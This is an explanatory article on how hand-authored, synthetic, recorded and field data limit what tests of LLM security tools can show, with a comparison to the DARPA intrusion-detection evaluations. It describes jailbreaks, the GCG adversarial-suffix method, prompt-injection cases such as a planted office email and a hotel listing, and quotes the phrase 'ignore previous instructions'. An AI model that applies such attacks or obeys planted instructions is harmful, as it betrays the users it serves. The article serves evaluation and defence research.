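# Hand-authored, synthetic and recorded data in tests of AI security tools, and what each lets a study claim

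## What is being tested, and where do the test data come from?

AI security tools are programs that find, flag or block attacks on systems built around large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots and software assistants. Many of these systems are now agents, in which the model also calls tools, such as a mail client, a payment service or a web browser, and acts on what they return. Developers test a security tool by running it on a collection of cases and counting how often it gets them right. People write some cases by hand, scripts and language models generate others in bulk, and some are logs of what real models and users did. The source and number of cases limit what anyone can conclude from the score.

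### The tools

A malicious-prompt detector scores a piece of text and flags it when the score passes a threshold. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares several designs. PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, both from Meta, are classifiers that use only the text. An activation probe uses the numbers inside a language model just after it has processed the user's message, and a small statistical model learns which patterns in them go with attacks. A probe therefore needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually lack.

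"Malicious" covers several kinds of input. The plainest is a harmful request, which the model should refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get such a request through anyway, using role-play, an odd encoding or some other framing trick. For example, if a school has told its homework chatbot never to write finished essays, a pupil might ask it to play an old teacher reading a model essay aloud. In a prompt injection, the attacker's instructions sit in material that the system reads while it works for someone else. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a hotel recommendation, where one hotel's listing contains an instruction to always pick that hotel. Unlike the pupil, this user is not the attacker, and may end up in a worse hotel.

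Agents also leave a trace, the record of the steps and tool calls an agent made in one session. For each call, it holds the tool's name, the arguments the agent passed and the reply. If a user asks how many appointments she has on 15 May, the trace might consist of one call to the calendar tool with that date as its argument, the two appointments it returned, and the agent's answer. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) argue in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that the trace is a natural place to look for a hijack, because a hijacked agent has to act through its tools. One monitor they tested, AlignmentCheck, uses an LLM to compare each new action with what the user originally wanted, given the earlier steps, and to report any action that serves some other purpose. In their set-up, it received the tool names and arguments but none of the replies, so its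 input never included the injected text. Other monitors apply fixed rules or learn which sequences of calls are normal. All of these count as detectors too, since they sort sessions into malicious and harmless.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures, and a red-teaming tool automates the search. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such tool, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It adds a string of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) to a request that the model would normally refuse. At each step it uses the model's gradients to pick replacement tokens likely to make the answer begin with something like "Sure, here's", tries a batch of 512 swaps and keeps the best. After 500 steps the string looks mostly like gibberish, and the model often complies with the request. Testing such a tool requires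 a target model, a list of goals and a judge (a person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded).

### The three parts of provenance

Hand-authored data are test cases that people write one by one. The writers may include the tool's own developers. Synthetic data come from templates, scripts or a language model. A recorded run is a log of what an actual model did in a trial. Field data are inputs or attacks that researchers collect from systems in ordinary use or from the open web.

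A single term such as "hand-authored", "synthetic" or "recorded" rarely describes a whole dataset. The provenance of a test case has three parts, which are who or what produced the input, whether an actual model produced the behaviour being scored, and who assigned the label. These can differ within the same case, and four datasets combine them in different ways. AdvBench contains the harmful strings and requests on which Zou and colleagues tested their method. AgentDojo simulates workplaces, banks and travel sites where agents carry out tasks and may encounter injections. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides 12,536 agent sessions with a label on every step. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provides a million conversations from a public chat website.

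| Dataset | Who produced the input? | Did an actual model behave? | Who assigned the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, from Zou and colleagues | A language model, imitating examples the researchers wrote | Not in the dataset; each study runs its own target | An exact-match rule for strings, sometimes a person for requests |
| AgentDojo, from Debenedetti and colleagues | People wrote the tasks; models helped fill the mailboxes and calendars | Yes, real models run the tasks | Check functions in code |
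| AgentDrift, from Pinjari and Saint-Germain | A language model | No, the same model wrote the agent's part | The same model under fixed rules, with a hand audit of a sample |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, from Zheng and colleagues | Visitors to the website | Yes, 25 models | OpenAI's moderation classifier |

AdvBench is mostly synthetic, though it is easy to mistake for hand-authored data. The researchers wrote 100 strings and 50 requests by hand, then showed five at a time to a model without safety training, which produced ten new ones per round. The published lists hold 500 of each. They do not record how any target model responded, so a success rate on AdvBench is specific to the target and judge that a study chose.

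In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals by hand. They paired every task with every goal within each of four settings (for example, 40 tasks with 6 goals in the workspace and 16 with 9 in the bank), which produced 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 combinations. Because the tasks are instructions, each new model that attempts them produces new recorded runs. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports tests of 13 models from six providers in the same four settings.

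AgentDojo labels each run using code that inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards, for instance to check whether an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred this to an LLM judge because an injection that can hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. However, some attacks aim only to stop the agent from finishing the user's task, and Abbasi and colleagues note that AgentDojo counts these runs as compromised exactly when the task is left undone. An agent that failed because it wasn't capable of the task would presumably get the same label.

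A single call to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, generated each AgentDrift session, including the agent's thoughts, its tool calls, the tools' replies and the step labels, so no agent ever ran. Pinjari and Saint-Germain say the labels are "not independent human gold annotations". The dataset includes 1,500 hard negatives, which are harmless cases that look like attacks, such as a colleague's email asking for a document to go to the company's own audit address. When the researchers asked the same model to review its work, it rejected 1,494 of these, typically on the grounds that the suspicious-looking content should be labelled malicious. A manual audit of 1,200 sessions found the original labels 99.6 percent accurate. If the researchers had followed the model's review, almost every hard negative would have been labelled an attack, and a detector that correctly let them pass would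 have been marked wrong.

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains real users' prompts and real model answers, but its labels are a weak point. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged about 5 percent of the conversations, and Zheng and colleagues warn that it probably missed many more. They count a jailbreak attempt when the classifier flags something the user wrote, and a success when it flags something the model wrote. Their tally for GPT-4, 109 successes in 368 attempts, therefore depends on the same classifier for both counts. The conversations also don't entirely reflect ordinary use. Most visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models, some prompts look as if scripts had submitted them, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions.

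### The measures, from one table of counts

Pinjari and Saint-Germain ran a deliberately crude detector on the 1,881 sessions they had set aside for testing. It is a logistic regression on six surface features, among them the number of outside email recipients and of suspicious keywords. These are its results:

| What the session contained | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 460 | 371 | 831 |
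| Failed attack (the agent resisted) | 42 | 183 | 225 |
| Hard negative | 26 | 199 | 225 |
| Ordinary harmless session | 63 | 537 | 600 |
| All sessions | 591 | 1,290 | 1,881 |

Pinjari and Saint-Germain treat only the successful attacks as attacks, and everything else as negatives. On that reading:

- Recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags, is 460 out of 831, or 0.554.
- The false-positive rate, the share of negatives that it flags, is 131 out of 1,050, or 0.125.
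- Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is 460 out of 591, or 0.778.
- Prevalence, the share of all cases that are attacks, is 831 out of 1,881, or 0.44.

Recall is calculated only from the attacks and the false-positive rate only from the negatives, so neither depends on the prevalence of attacks in the test set. Precision does depend on prevalence, which was 44 percent because of the quotas the builders set. With a lower prevalence, the same detector would have had lower precision.

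The counts also depend on the definition of an attack. A security team might well want to know about failed attempts. If these are counted as positives, recall drops to 502 out of 1,056, or 0.475, and precision rises to 0.849, although the detector's flags have not changed.

All these figures are for a single threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers every threshold, so computing it requires the detector's scores as well as its flags. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen negative. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking; the crude detector reached 0.734. Like recall, the AUROC does not depend on prevalence.

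Red-teaming studies mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that the judge counts as successful. In the table, 831 of the 1,056 attacks succeeded, or 79 percent. That rate follows from the builders' advance decision about how many attacks of each kind the generator should write, so it doesn't measure any agent's behavior. In AgentDojo the rate does measure behavior, because real models could have resisted the attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues got 47.7 percent against GPT-4o with an injection that used the right names for user and model, and 23.2 percent with one that got the user's name wrong.

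### Four claims a study may make

Suppose a team tries a new jailbreak method and an older one on the same system, and finds success rates of 65 and 40 percent. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this example to separate the description of a result from the inferences and value judgements that people draw from it. Nobody can dispute that more of the new method's attempts succeeded in that test, at least as the judge scored them. Whether the new method is better is another matter. For security tools it helps to distinguish four claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before. (The order is about evidence, not strict logic: a tool could protect a system well without beating any rival.)

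The most modest claim a study can make is that the tool works on the cases it was tested on. This claim requires an accurate count and labels that someone has checked. The crude detector flagged 460 of 831 successful attacks, which is true even though a language model invented all 831. A developer with a dozen hand-authored prompts can make this kind of claim.

To claim that a tool works on similar cases, a study has to define the larger group of cases it means, choose test cases that represent that group, and test enough of them that luck is an unlikely explanation. For AgentDrift, that group is narrow. Pinjari and Saint-Germain advise reading any result as a result on their generator's output, and nearly all of their 250 task templates appear in both the training and the test sessions, so the similar cases are new sessions of familiar tasks.

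A claim that one tool beats another must meet those requirements for both tools and measure them the same way. For red-teaming tools, that means comparable goals, the same definition of success and the same limit on attempts. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, the quantities behind the two success rates must be worth comparing, and each rate must validly measure its quantity. If the judge was more lenient towards the new jailbreak's style of answer, that leniency could explain the gap between 65 and 40 percent. Detectors raise a similar problem, because one can look better on recall just by flagging more of everything.

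The last claim, that the tool will protect a deployed system, is the one buyers care about, but test data alone seldom support it. The test cases have to resemble the traffic the system will receive, with attacks at something like their real prevalence, and false alarms have to be few enough for users to tolerate. When Debenedetti and colleagues put a prompt-injection detector in front of an agent, its false positives stopped so many legitimate tasks that the agent became markedly less useful. Real attackers also change their methods when a tool blocks them. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of trace detectors and found that only one included attackers who adapt.

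## What does each kind of data allow, and what does it cost?

Suppose a developer wants to test a detector that guards an email assistant. In the test case, a user asks the assistant to summarise the two latest emails, and one of them contains a planted instruction to send a message to an outside address. The developer can write this case by hand, have a language model write it, or run a real assistant on the emails and record what it does.

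For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest in which 839 people tried to make a simulated assistant send an unauthorised message. In most rounds, the message was the word "confirmation", sent to a set address. One successful email came from a "Nate", who asked his colleague to send the confirmation with "that cool tool you have available to you", complained that the boss was yelling at him and promised pizza and beer. The email reads like ordinary office mail, so it is a useful case to build in several ways.

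### A person writes the whole session

For hand-authored data, the developer writes the user's request, Nate's email and the assistant's call to its mail tool. She is certain of the label because she wrote the email as an attack and the tool call as a hijack. She also chooses which cases to cover, so she can add a harmless version in which a real colleague asks for a real confirmation. However, she is assuming that attackers write like this and that an assistant would obey, and nothing in her file supports either assumption. Each case also takes time to write, so hand-authored sets tend to stay small.

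Hand-authored benchmarks also miss what their authors overlook. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) report that every user prompt in AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn, leaves the sensitive details to whatever the agent reads. A typical prompt asks the agent to read payments.txt and pay the bill, so the account number and the amount both come from the file. Sequeira and Iqbal argue that a real user would often state at least one of these. The difference matters for detectors like theirs, which tracks where each value in an agent's tool calls came from and blocks suspicious calls, because in many attacks the account number also comes from a file.

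Dataset builders often choose which cases to keep. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who work with red-teaming datasets. Twelve had created their own and ten had reused existing ones. One interviewee, who built a dataset about social stigmas, asked people and read papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the US. Another preferred prompts about illegal activity to prompts about fake celebrity news, which he considered less serious. These decisions are defensible, but a model's score on the resulting dataset doesn't measure how it handles the excluded cases.

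Reusing a dataset saves the work of writing one, but it means accepting someone else's decisions. One interviewee deleted 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection, because he disagreed with their labels. Others complained that AdvBench and BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, contain many prompts that differ by only a few words. The interviews are limited evidence here. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students, and only three came from industry. The interview study also excluded datasets about security exploits, so its findings concern prompts for harmful content and apply to planted instructions only by analogy.

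A conflict arises when the same people write the tool and the test. A developer who knows that her detector reacts to outside addresses tends to write attacks with outside addresses, even if she has no wish to cheat. She also has little reason to keep trying until an attack gets past it. The contestants in LLMail-Inject had more reason to persist, because they knew which defences they faced and competed for prize money. Teams that got past a text classifier made an average of 89 failed submissions before their first success, and teams that got past a language model instructed to flag injections made an average of 506. A developer who stops after her detector catches a dozen of her own emails has made far fewer attempts than those teams needed.

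### A model writes a thousand variants

Next, the developer gives Nate's email to a language model and asks for a thousand versions with other names, tones and pretexts. She chooses the proportions, so she can ask for exactly 500 attacks and 500 harmless look-alikes. She has to assume that the model followed her instructions, that each attack would still work, and that the versions differ in ways that affect a detector's results. Generating the versions takes little effort, but checking them takes much more. Having the same model check them is risky. In AgentDrift, the model rejected nearly all of the hard negatives it had generated.

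Abdelnabi and colleagues tested whether generated attacks work. They had GPT-5.4 sort the successful human attacks from the contest's second phase into twelve families of technique and then write 500 new attacks. Of these, 90 triggered the forbidden tool call in GPT-5.4-mini and 10 did in GPT-5.2. They didn't refine the failures, so a more persistent generator might well do better. Still, a developer who labelled all 500 as attacks without running them would have a set in which 98 percent failed against GPT-5.2. This may not matter much for a detector that reads the email, since a failed attempt is still worth flagging, but a failed attack may leave no sign for a detector that reads the agent's trace.

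The thousand versions also share patterns from the generator, and a detector may learn to recognise those instead of the attack. A thousand rewrites of one email are not a thousand independent trials. To deal with this, one interviewee used a model to cover more topics and relied on people for the subtler prompts and the rare cases.

Besides scale, synthetic data lets a study repeat an event. Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* gave this reason in October 2025 for using synthetic environments in SentinelBench, a benchmark for agents that wait for something to happen and then act. If an agent's task is to watch a software project until it reaches 10,000 stars (bookmarks from other users), the real event happens once, and nobody can rerun it for the next agent. In a synthetic environment, the builders can make it happen as often as they like, at a time they set. SentinelBench is not a security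 benchmark, but a test that relies on a real attack on a real inbox has much the same problem.

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished version, which has 100 tasks in ten imitation web applications. Generative models produced 100 fictional people, 201 fictional organisations and associated content, including 260 emails. A server plays back a scripted timeline, so every agent faces the same events at the same times. This control also let the builders include 20 tasks in which the awaited event never happens, to catch agents that report success anyway.

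The team put most of its care into checking the tasks. Its members ran automatic tests on every task, read every prompt and tried most of the tasks themselves. In one task, the agent had to report any messages about failures in a payment system, but some filler messages complained about the checkout page. An agent could reasonably have treated those complaints as reports of a payment failure, so the team replaced the filler.

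Maldaner and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of events is artificial and that the sites are incomplete copies, with gaps that an agent will find if it explores for long enough. A synthetic inbox for Nate's email would have similar faults, such as too little old clutter and an attack timed for the builder's convenience.

### A real assistant reads the email

Now the developer puts Nate's email in a test mailbox, connects a real model and records what happens. She then knows what this model did with these tools and this system prompt on this occasion, so she doesn't have to guess how an assistant would behave. Code can often assign the label too. LLMail-Inject counted a success only if the email reached the assistant, the defence failed to detect it, and the assistant called the mail tool with the right address and content. Code could not determine whether a failed submission was a genuine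 attempt, so Abdelnabi and colleagues used a language model to classify the failed submissions. They checked 200 of its labels by hand and agreed with 198.

Sequeira and Iqbal recorded their traces once and replayed them for every version of their detector, because they expected fresh runs to differ each time and make the versions harder to compare. But replay suits only tools that only monitor the agent. CaMeL, a defence that changes how the agent plans and carries out its work, could not be tested on recorded traces, because the agent would have produced different ones under CaMeL.

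Changing the model affects an attack's success rate more than repeating the attack on the same model. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest on models that were not used in it. The attacks succeeded 58 percent of the time against GPT-4o, 47 percent against GPT-5 mini and 22.8 percent against GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. A success rate from recorded runs may therefore be out of date after the next model release.

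Successful attacks also become scarce as systems improve. The first phase of the contest drew 370,724 submissions, but only about 3,000 got past the defences and made the assistant send the required message. In the second phase, which used stronger defences, no submission succeeded against GPT-4o-mini when all of them were switched on. This leaves few hijacked sessions for testing a trace detector. The developer could get more by switching to a weaker model, but she would then be testing her detector on that model's mistakes.

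Recorded runs cost money too. In SentinelBench, the median ten-minute task with GPT-5.4 cost $0.23 or $1.17, depending on which waiting tool the agent had. When the team stretched the tasks to up to 40 minutes, the medians rose to $0.48 and $4.65, and one run cost $31.15. Summarising two emails should be far cheaper, but a test set needs many runs, and somebody has to label the ones that code can't. An interviewee who helped run red-teaming competitions said one competition produced more than two million interactions, far too many to hire people to read. Language models can score them instead, but another interviewee found that they gave the same prompt different scores on different occasions. A third said OpenAI had cut off his lab's access because its red-teaming work broke the terms of use.

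### How Agent-Sentry combined them

Sequeira and Iqbal started with the hand-authored tasks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which have 146 user tasks and 63 injection tasks for seven agents. They ran the agents and kept 670 traces, 126 benign and 544 attack. They included a trace in the attack group only if the injection had its intended effect. Because they kept only 126 benign traces for 146 user tasks, at least 20 user tasks have no benign trace.

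The shopping agent had 11 benign traces. The version of Agent-Sentry that uses a trained classifier allowed 4 of them (36.4 percent), and allowing one more would have raised the figure by nine points. Attack traces were plentiful for only one phrasing of the injection, which yielded 532 successful attacks, while two others yielded 78 and 65.

Sequeira and Iqbal built a larger set for two reasons. A classifier needs many varied examples of legitimate behaviour, and they wanted users who state some of the sensitive details themselves. A language model proposed 757 new user tasks, each of which they validated by running it on the agent, and they added 3,734 paraphrases. The result was 5,380 traces, of which 3,299 were benign and 2,081 were successful attacks. The benign traces number between 237 and 681 per agent. (Elsewhere the paper says at least 5,000 per agent, which its own counts contradict.)

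The case for paraphrases is that an agent responds to a reworded request with slightly different steps, such as an extra look-up, so each paraphrase adds a distinct trace. That is reasonable for a detector that uses the structure of a session. However, the attacker goals are unchanged from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The extended set therefore combines synthetic requests, hand-authored attacker goals and recorded behaviour, and most of its new variety is in the harmless data.

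The choice of test set changes which tool looks better. The table gives the share of harmless sessions that each tool allowed. Progent is a competing security tool that enforces written rules about tool use.

| Test set | Agent-Sentry, trained classifier | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 69.1% | 93.7% |
| Extended set | 96.4% | 69.2% |

Agent-Sentry thus does far better than Progent on the extended set, which its own developers built, and far worse on the original set, which others wrote. This doesn't prove that the extended set is unfair. Sequeira and Iqbal argue that its prompts are closer to what users write, which may well be true, and that the original set has too few benign traces to train the classifier properly. But the comparison depends on the claim about users, and they offer no sample of real requests to support it.

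The paper's headline figures come from another version of the tool, which uses rules instead of a trained classifier. On the original tasks, it allowed 95.1 percent of benign sessions and blocked 94.3 percent of attacks, but the developers had fitted the rules to the same traces they tested on. They justify this by saying the rival tools' policies also depend on full knowledge of the tools and the environment. On traces held out from the fitting, it allowed 87.1 percent of benign sessions and blocked 93.2 percent of attacks.

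### Someone finds the attack in the wild

The developer could also look for emails like Nate's in real inboxes. She would then know that somebody had sent them, but she would be reading other people's mail, and few companies could let her do that or publish what she found. Even harmless real email is hard to get. Abdelnabi and colleagues set their detectors' thresholds partly on 300 synthetic emails and measured false alarms on the Enron corpus, a public collection of one company's mail that researchers have used since 2004.

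The open web poses less of a privacy problem. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". The collection took about four weeks on 50 parallel workers and produced 27,860 matches. More than half were false, many of them from tutorials, documentation or news about prompt injection. The remaining 12,075 were confirmed injections, found on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

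Those 12,075 cases include much repetition. After Khodayari and colleagues added cases from two other search services, 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the total. The labels also involve judgement. Two reviewers inspected the matches, mostly in groups, but accepted every match in a page's HTTP headers (technical information that a server sends along with the page) because they considered such phrases to have no ordinary use there. Many injections came from site owners who wanted to protect their content from AI systems or to identify automated visitors. A user whose assistant stops working may consider these attacks, even if the publisher does not.

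A search for known phrases also finds only attacks that use them. It would probably have missed Nate's email, which contains nothing like "ignore previous instructions". And attackers keep changing what they write. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed someone who collects attacks by running competitions, who said that no dataset could be called representative because the target keeps moving.

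The trade-offs, side by side:

| Kind of data | What the builder knows | What the builder assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-authored | The intended label, and which situations the set covers | Attackers and agents behave as the author imagines | Time for every case, so there are few; a conflict of interest if the author also built the tool |
| Synthetic | The instructions to the generator, and the balance of the set | The labels are right, the attacks would work, and the variants differ in more than wording | Little to generate, more to check; the generator's habits affect every case |
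| Recorded run | What one model did, in one setup, on one occasion | It would do the same on a repeat or after an update | Model fees and a working test environment; few successful attacks once models resist |
| Field | Somebody really wrote or did this | The labels are right, and the search did not miss whole types of attack | Large searches, privacy limits and manual labelling, for few attacks |

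## What happened when earlier security research moved from made data to real data?

Early results in network intrusion detection and the search for flaws in program code came from data that was easy to share and score. When other researchers later tested with real traffic, human attackers and carefully labelled code, performance was much worse, for different reasons in each field. The harmless traffic in the early network data was too tidy, while much of the early code data was real but had the wrong labels.

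### A simulated Air Force base

An intrusion detection system monitors a network or a computer and raises an alarm at signs of an attack. Some systems look for signatures, the patterns left by known attacks. Others, called anomaly detectors, learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. In the late 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding several such systems and wanted to compare them. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the comparison in 1998 and 1999.

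The laboratory would have preferred real traffic. In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lippmann, Fried and colleagues explain that they first considered recording a working network while attacking parts of it, but this would have exposed private information and might have damaged systems that people needed. They then considered removing the private information from recorded traffic and inserting attacks afterwards, but somebody would have had to examine every email, file transfer and web session, and the attacks might have stood out from the surrounding traffic. So the team built a private network and generated all the traffic on it.

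This network imitated the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet. Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers, and a few physical machines simulated thousands. Some of the emails came from public mailing lists, and the team generated others to match the frequencies of words and word pairs in about 10,000 real messages. The team then launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types. Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of labelled traffic, ran them on two weeks of unlabelled traffic, and sent back lists of the attacks they had found.

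At ten false alarms a day, the best systems caught 63 to 93 percent of attacks whose types had appeared in the training weeks. They did much worse on new types in two of the four attack categories, so the second evaluation concentrated on new attacks. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues) reports tests of 18 systems from eight sites on more than 200 attacks of 58 types. The best system in each category caught, on average, 72 percent of familiar, undisguised attacks and 19 percent of new ones. Most systems raised fewer than ten false alarms a day.

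The laboratory also wanted to give the field a shared dataset, as DARPA had done for speech recognition, where yearly contests on common recordings had sped up progress. The laboratory succeeded in this, and more than 90 sites downloaded some or all of the 1998 data. A data-mining conference also used a processed part of it for a contest with 24 entrants.

### Two critiques of the simulation

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (November 2000), McHugh reviewed the public record of the evaluations. His main complaint was that the evaluators said their traffic resembled that of Air Force bases but published little about how they had measured the resemblance. In particular, nobody had shown that a detector would raise false alarms on the simulated traffic about as often as on real traffic. False alarms come entirely from harmless traffic, so the low false-alarm figures depended on how realistic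 the simulated harmless traffic was.

McHugh doubted that realism for several reasons. Real internet traffic contains a lot of what network engineers call "crud", such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, and he found no sign that the evaluators had included it. The traffic volume also looked low. Four training days that he checked averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500.

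The attacks were also oddly distributed. Scans and probes far outnumber all other attacks in practice, but there were only 64 of them in the test, compared with 114, 34 and 99 attacks in the other three categories. Most attacks targeted a handful of machines, so an entrant could have reduced false alarms by ignoring the rest of the base, though McHugh didn't accuse anyone of doing this.

He also did not claim that these faults had distorted the results. When he asked whether they mattered, he answered "Perhaps and perhaps not". He argued that the burden of proof lay with the experimenters, who could have run a pilot study to check. He quoted Stephen Moshier, an early researcher on systems that pick out words in speech, who had found that the outcome of comparing techniques changed when he switched test collections. The results became stable only when Moshier made the collection much larger.

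In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) provided the evidence that McHugh had lacked. They wrote a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It reads one byte of the packet that opens a connection and flags any value that did not appear in the training data. When they set it to read the third byte of the sender's internet address, it caught 79 of 177 attacks, or 45 percent, with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the official 1999 evaluation had caught between 40 and 55 percent of the attacks they were designed to detect.

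Mahoney and Chan then added real traffic from a university department's server, adjusting its timestamps so that the two streams appeared to arrive together. The detector still read the same byte, but it now caught none of the 177 attacks.

Flagging unfamiliar addresses had worked at first because the simulated base had so few visitors. Only 29 outside addresses opened connections to it during the attack-free weeks, and half of them appeared in the first 0.1 percent of the traffic. After that, an unfamiliar address was a strong sign of an attack. The university server received connections from 24,924 addresses, more than half of which first appeared in the second half of the recordings. On a public web server, an unfamiliar address usually belongs to a new visitor.

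The simulation was too regular in other ways. All 214 simulated requests for a secure login listed the same version of the client software, compared with 32 versions in 666 real requests. Simulated web requests came from five versions of one browser family, while real ones came from 807 programs and sometimes contained spelling mistakes. Attack packets also tended to differ by one from normal packets in a counter that goes down at each router. Mahoney and Chan believe this was because the evaluators had generated attacks and normal traffic on different physical machines. A detector that used this counter would have been detecting how the laboratory's machines were connected, rather than the attacks themselves.

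Serious detectors had benefited from these artefacts too. Mahoney and Chan ran five, four of which they had developed themselves, on the simulated traffic and on the mixture. For each attack caught, they also judged whether the feature behind the alarm had any plausible connection with the attack. (The table allows 100 false alarms per detector, except for SPADE, which had 200.)

| Detector | Caught in simulated traffic | With a plausible reason | Caught in mixed traffic | With a plausible reason |
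|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| SPADE | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Every detector lost more than half of its detections. Many of the lost detections had no plausible basis, but plausible ones were lost too, because real traffic produces more false alarms and can push a genuine detection below the threshold. The five detectors still ranked in the same order, so someone who had used the simulated data only to choose among them would have made the same choice. But five detectors, mostly from one laboratory, are too few to show that rankings generally stay the same.

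The experiment has other limits. The attacks were still the scripted ones from 1999. All the real traffic came from one server, and most of it dated from late 2002, so some of its variety reflects newer software. It also contained at least 33 suspicious web requests, and Mahoney and Chan note that unlabelled attacks in the training traffic could have hidden some of the labelled ones. They also admit that their judgements of what counts as a plausible reason are somewhat subjective.

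### What the simulated data did support

McHugh accepted one of the laboratory's main findings, that the systems were very poor at detecting new attacks. This finding hardly depended on the background traffic, and he thought the evaluators could have reached it with much less work. A detector that misses an attack in unusually tidy traffic will probably miss it in messier traffic too, so the simulation gave better evidence that a detector fails than that it works. Lippmann and colleagues had themselves warned readers not to misinterpret the low false-alarm rates, which they thought might be due to the low volume and fairly fixed mix of the traffic. They planned to check the rates on live networks.

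The case for sharing the data was also strong. Many detectors need the contents of packets, but public collections of real traffic left them out because they could include private mail and passwords. Mahoney and Chan acknowledged that privacy usually prevents the release of recordings like theirs, so other researchers could repeat only part of their experiment. McHugh criticised the laboratory's collection but called it the only substantial body of data for repeatable comparisons. None of the critics proposed discarding it, and Mahoney and Chan suggested keeping the labelled attacks, which had been expensive to produce, and adding real background traffic from wherever a researcher could record it.

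Many researchers kept using only synthetic data. In *StealthCup*, Kern, Steffan and colleagues (2025) report that most academic work still tests intrusion detectors on synthetic datasets such as NSL-KDD, a revised version of the data from the KDD Cup 1999 data-mining contest. They consider such datasets useful for checking that a new version of a tool hasn't become worse, but a weak guide to how well it performs in the field.

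### Human attackers on a model network

Kern and colleagues changed the attacks instead of the background traffic. They built a copy of a company network connected to a simulated industrial plant, and invited professional security testers and academic researchers to break in. Fifty-two people in 12 teams took part, each team with its own copy of 13 servers. The teams had two objectives, one in the office network and one in the plant. Every alarm added to a team's penalty. Teams could see the alarms almost immediately and start again if they had set off too many.

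Before the event, the organisers carried out the planned attacks themselves and wrote detection rules for two open-source products, Wazuh and Suricata. With those rules, the products detected every planned attack. The test was hand-authored, and the same people had tuned the tools.

The competitors did not repeat that test. Eight teams completed the office objective, and one completed the plant objective without help. The organisers then compared the teams' written accounts with the alarms from seven detection set-ups, which used the two open-source products and two commercial ones. Of the 32 attack techniques used, 11 set off no alarm in any set-up. The 32 techniques may not match the organisers' original list, so the detection rates of 100 percent and 66 percent are not strictly comparable. One technique set off alarms in early runs but not in later ones, apparently because teams had learned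 from the alarms what to avoid.

The false-alarm results are harder to use. Kern and colleagues report "false-positive rates" above 90 percent for the open-source systems, but they mean the share of alerts that were harmless (one minus precision). In the detailed results for three teams, only Wazuh exceeded 90 percent, and only for two of the teams. Its share for the third was about 68 percent, while Suricata's was between 0 and 14 percent. Much of Wazuh's total came from routine events, such as successful logins, which it records as low-severity alerts. The network also had almost no simulated users, so these figures are weak evidence of how many false alarms a busy office would get.

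Two makers of anomaly detectors declined to take part because their products need about 500 devices to learn what is normal. The results therefore leave out the kind of detector that had depended most on the artefacts in the 1999 data.

To judge realism, StealthCup's organisers compared the attacks with a US government advisory on Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the advisory links to the Chinese state. They found evidence of all 28 of the group's techniques that could apply to their network, 19 in the teams' reports and 9 only in the logs. The organisers decided which techniques could apply, and the categories are broad, so the overlap shows that the competitors took the same kinds of steps as Volt Typhoon, but not necessarily with the same skill. Neither StealthCup nor Mahoney and Chan's test combined live attackers with ordinary traffic, since StealthCup had hardly any ordinary traffic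 and Mahoney and Chan used scripted attacks.

### Real code with the wrong labels

Research on software vulnerability detectors shows that collecting real data is not enough. A typical learned detector takes one function, a short unit of a program, as input and predicts whether it contains a security flaw. Researchers trained early detectors on synthetic code, where the flaws were less complicated than in real programs. They then turned to open-source projects, whose public histories record every change, including fixes for known flaws.

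Real code gave dataset builders hundreds of thousands of functions, but no labels. When a change fixed a security flaw, most builders labelled the old version of every function it touched as vulnerable. If a programmer added a missing length check to one function and, in the same change, tidied the spacing in a second and added an error message to a third, this rule labelled all three as vulnerable, although only the first was.

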